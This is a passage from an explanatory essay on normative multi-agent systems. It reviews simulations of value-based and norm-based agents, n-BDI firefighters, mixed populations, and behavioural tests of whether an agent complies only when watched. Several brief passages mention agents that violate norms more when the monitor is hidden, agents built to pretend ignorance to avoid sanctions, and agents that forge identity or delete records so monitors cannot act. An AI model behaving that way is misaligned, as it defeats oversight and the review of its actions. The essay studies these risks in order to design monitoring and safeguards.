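The value-based agents came closest to the human data, but Mercuur and colleagues had tuned them to the same data. They tried about 80,000 combinations of the average and the spread of the agents' weights, and kept the one that best matched the human demands and acceptance rate. With two adjustable numbers and two targets, a close match is weak evidence that people reason this way. The norm-based agents did have a real problem, though, because their acceptance rate settled at either 50 or 100 per cent whatever their starting behaviour. The rate of 50 per cent arises because a responder that rejects every above-average demand will reject about half of all demands.

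Over ten rounds, human proposers gradually demanded slightly more. The value-based agents could not reproduce this because their behaviour never changes. Norm-based proposers, which began with the human first-round figures, matched the average human demand in almost every round, but norm-based responders again rejected far too often. Mixed groups matched the human data best overall. With about ten norm-based agents among the 32 players, most of the averages fell within the range of uncertainty around the human data. No mixture matched all the averages, and none reproduced the rise in human acceptance after round five.

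Mercuur and colleagues conclude that values keep behaviour stable while norms let it change. This partly reflects the design of their agents, because the value-based ones could not learn. Values can also make behaviour change, as in the care robot, where a value becomes less urgent once the robot has satisfied it.

The experiment does not compare two of the three levels either. The value-based agents ignore norms, and the norm-based agents always do what they think others expect, so neither type decides whether to comply. Each agent in the mixed groups has only one kind of motive, so these groups don't show how an agent with both would play.

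### Three kinds of firefighter

A test in Criado Pacheco's thesis comes closer to comparing levels. It uses three versions of a simulated firefighter that searches a burning building for victims and leads them to the door while the fire spreads. The first version ignores norms. The second has a fixed rule to leave when the share of nearby squares on fire reaches a threshold. The third uses the n-BDI design to represent an obligation to leave when the danger is too great and a permission to stay when a victim is within reach, and it works out which norm matters more at the moment.

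The thesis ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of building size, door size and number of victims. The success score multiplies the share of savable victims rescued by the firefighter's survival rate:

| Firefighter | Victims rescued | Firefighter survives | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores norms | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Follows a fixed rule | 74% | 62% | 40% |
| Weighs two norms (n-BDI) | 65% | 93% | 60% |

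The score rises with each version, but the n-BDI firefighter's advantage over the fixed-rule version depends on their thresholds, which the simulation set at random. With low thresholds, which made the firefighters cautious, the fixed rule scored 45 per cent and n-BDI 44. With medium thresholds the scores were 53 and 66, and with high ones they were 23 and 68. Deliberation thus helped mainly by reducing the damage from a badly chosen threshold.

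The n-BDI firefighter also had a permission that the fixed rule lacked, which let it stay for a victim within reach. A programmer could have added this exception to the fixed rule. The test didn't include that version, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from weighing norms and how much from having a better set of them.

### Mixed populations

Open systems are likely to contain agents of several kinds. In one simulation, 50 agents could request and share web services; some were EMIL-I-A agents and the rest were self-interested learners. The two possible norms were to always share and to share only when the quality was high. More requests succeeded when there were more EMIL-I-A agents. The self-interested learners requested services but never shared their own or punished anyone. The two types differed in whether they recognised norms as well as in whether they internalised them,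 so the result does not isolate the benefit of internalisation.

A few informed agents can be enough to establish a norm. In a population of 50 EMIL-I-A agents, the norms spread when five agents knew them at the start, but the agents never recognised the norms when none of them did.

Mixed populations also raise a question of fairness. People often excuse children who break a rule they do not understand. Rauwolf and colleagues ask whether an agent with a deeper awareness of norms should sanction one that will never understand why it was sanctioned. If ignorant agents go unsanctioned, designers have a reason to build agents that are ignorant or pretend to be. A sanction can still be useful if it changes the behaviour of an agent that learns only from penalties.

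*Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a system treat violations differently according to the kind of disobedience. The system would sanction some offenders but also record their disobedience as a sign that the norm may need reform. It would sanction trolls too, but exclude them from the reform process. The system would therefore have to identify the kind of disobedience, and trolls have an incentive to pose as reformers.

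### Testing an agent's level

An observer who can't inspect an agent's program could try four experiments: change the penalty, hide the monitor, introduce a new norm, and remove the purpose of an existing one. If a filter is blocking violations, the observer has to switch it off first, in a safe copy of the system. Suppose the norm is the vaccination centre's ban on giving doses to relatives. Different agents might respond as follows:

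| Agent | Larger penalty | Hidden monitor | Arbitrary new norm | Purpose removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded to comply | No change | Complies | Ignores it | Complies |
| Weighs penalties | Complies more | Violates more | Complies if the penalty is large enough | No change |
| Has internalised the ban | No change | Complies | Weighs it | Complies |
| Acts on values, ignores norms | No change | No change | Ignores it | Gives the dose |
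| Value-aware | May comply more | Usually complies | Weighs it | Gives the dose or proposes an exception |

Changing the penalty can show whether an agent represents it, but only if the change is large enough to alter the agent's decision. If a violation gains the agent 10 and the chance of a penalty is one in five, a fine above 50 deters it. Raising the fine from 60 to 100 would therefore have no effect, even on an agent that calculates perfectly. An agent that responds as soon as it reads about the new fine must represent the penalty somehow, but one that responds only after paying it several times may just have learned from the losses.

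If an agent violates a norm more often when the monitor is hidden, its compliance depended at least partly on the risk of detection. If it doesn't, the agent may be hard-coded to comply, have internalised the norm, care about fairness, or suspect that someone is still watching. Rare violations are also easy to miss. An agent that violates a norm in 1 per cent of unmonitored cases has a 37 per cent chance of getting through 100 trials without a violation. It takes about 300 trials to reduce that chance to 5 per cent.

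One way to test an agent is to introduce an arbitrary new norm, such as that every request must end with the name of a colour. An agent is unlikely to do this out of habit or because of its values, so immediate compliance is good evidence that it can read a norm and act on it. Compliance doesn't show that the agent could decide to violate the norm. Failure is harder to interpret, because the agent may have understood the norm but had no plan for complying.

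Another test removes the norm's purpose. The observer arranges a case in which the dose would otherwise be wasted and nobody loses out if the relative gets it. An agent that now gives the dose or asks for an exception may understand what the ban is for, but it may also have a stored exception or want to use the dose. A better test is a norm that has lost its purpose but still benefits the agent. A value-aware agent might propose abolishing such a norm, while a self-interested one has no reason to object to it. An agent that doesn't object may still be value-aware, since it may think that stable rules are worth keeping.

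The tests are more informative when used together. Changing the penalty and hiding the monitor cannot distinguish a hard-coded agent from one that has internalised the ban, but introducing a new norm can. Removing the ban's purpose may not distinguish an agent that ignores norms from a value-aware one, and introducing a new norm also helps to separate those two.

Even a full set of results describes only behaviour. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* argues that whether an agent is trustworthy also depends on how it uses its knowledge to make decisions, and criticises current methods for relying mainly on behavioural criteria. An observer can look for the norm in a BDI agent's program, but asking a language model for its reasons is a weak substitute, since Rakshit and colleagues found that stated values often failed to appear in the advice that followed.

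### Is a higher level better?

The main argument for the higher levels is that they let agents adapt to new rules and unforeseen cases, which helps most when circumstances change often and exceptions are common.

Flexibility also makes agents harder to predict, and many norms are useful because everyone can rely on them. Suppose a manoeuvre works only if ten agents all follow the same rule, and each departs from it in 2 per cent of cases for what seems a good reason. If they decide independently, all ten comply only about 82 per cent of the time. Each agent might be right about its own case and still disrupt the others' plans. For a convention such as driving on the left, it matters more that drivers agree than which side they choose, so an agent gains little by reconsidering it.

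Deliberation also takes time. A car travelling at 20 metres a second covers ten metres in the half second its software takes to decide. Rauwolf and colleagues add that awareness of a law that nobody follows or enforces may only burden an agent. Internalising a norm reduces deliberation, but it makes the agent less likely to notice when the norm no longer makes sense.

More deliberation does not guarantee better results, even for the agent itself. Criado Pacheco reports simulations by López y López and colleagues in which agents that put their own goals first were not certain to achieve more of them, because their goals conflicted and they were punished. Societies whose agents put social goals first were more stable. The best level therefore depends on the norm and the setting, and one agent could reasonably follow some norms automatically while questioning others.

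A system of value-aware agents may still need to block some actions outright, partly because its other safeguards depend on it. If an agent can forge its identity or delete the record of what it did, monitors can't tell whom to sanction, and nobody can review its reasons. Criado Pacheco describes systems that make it impossible to violate the norms that protect the application's integrity, and use sanctions for norms that they can't fully verify or that agents may have good reason to violate.

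Blocking also works on agents at every level, so the system doesn't have to identify the value-aware ones first. This matters most where a single mistake would be disastrous. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* gives the standard for safety-critical systems as about one failure per 100 million hours, and notes that AI components alone can't currently guarantee this. Confirming such a rate by observation, with 95 per cent confidence, would take about 300 million hours without a failure, or some 34,000 years of operation by a single agent. Engineers can instead analyse a simple filter directly, provided it has the right information.

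In the vaccination centre, the freezer could be built to lock in any dose that has been too warm, because injecting a spoiled vaccine serves no value. Blocking violations of the ban on relatives makes less sense, because an agent could have a good reason to break it and the centre can review the decision afterwards.
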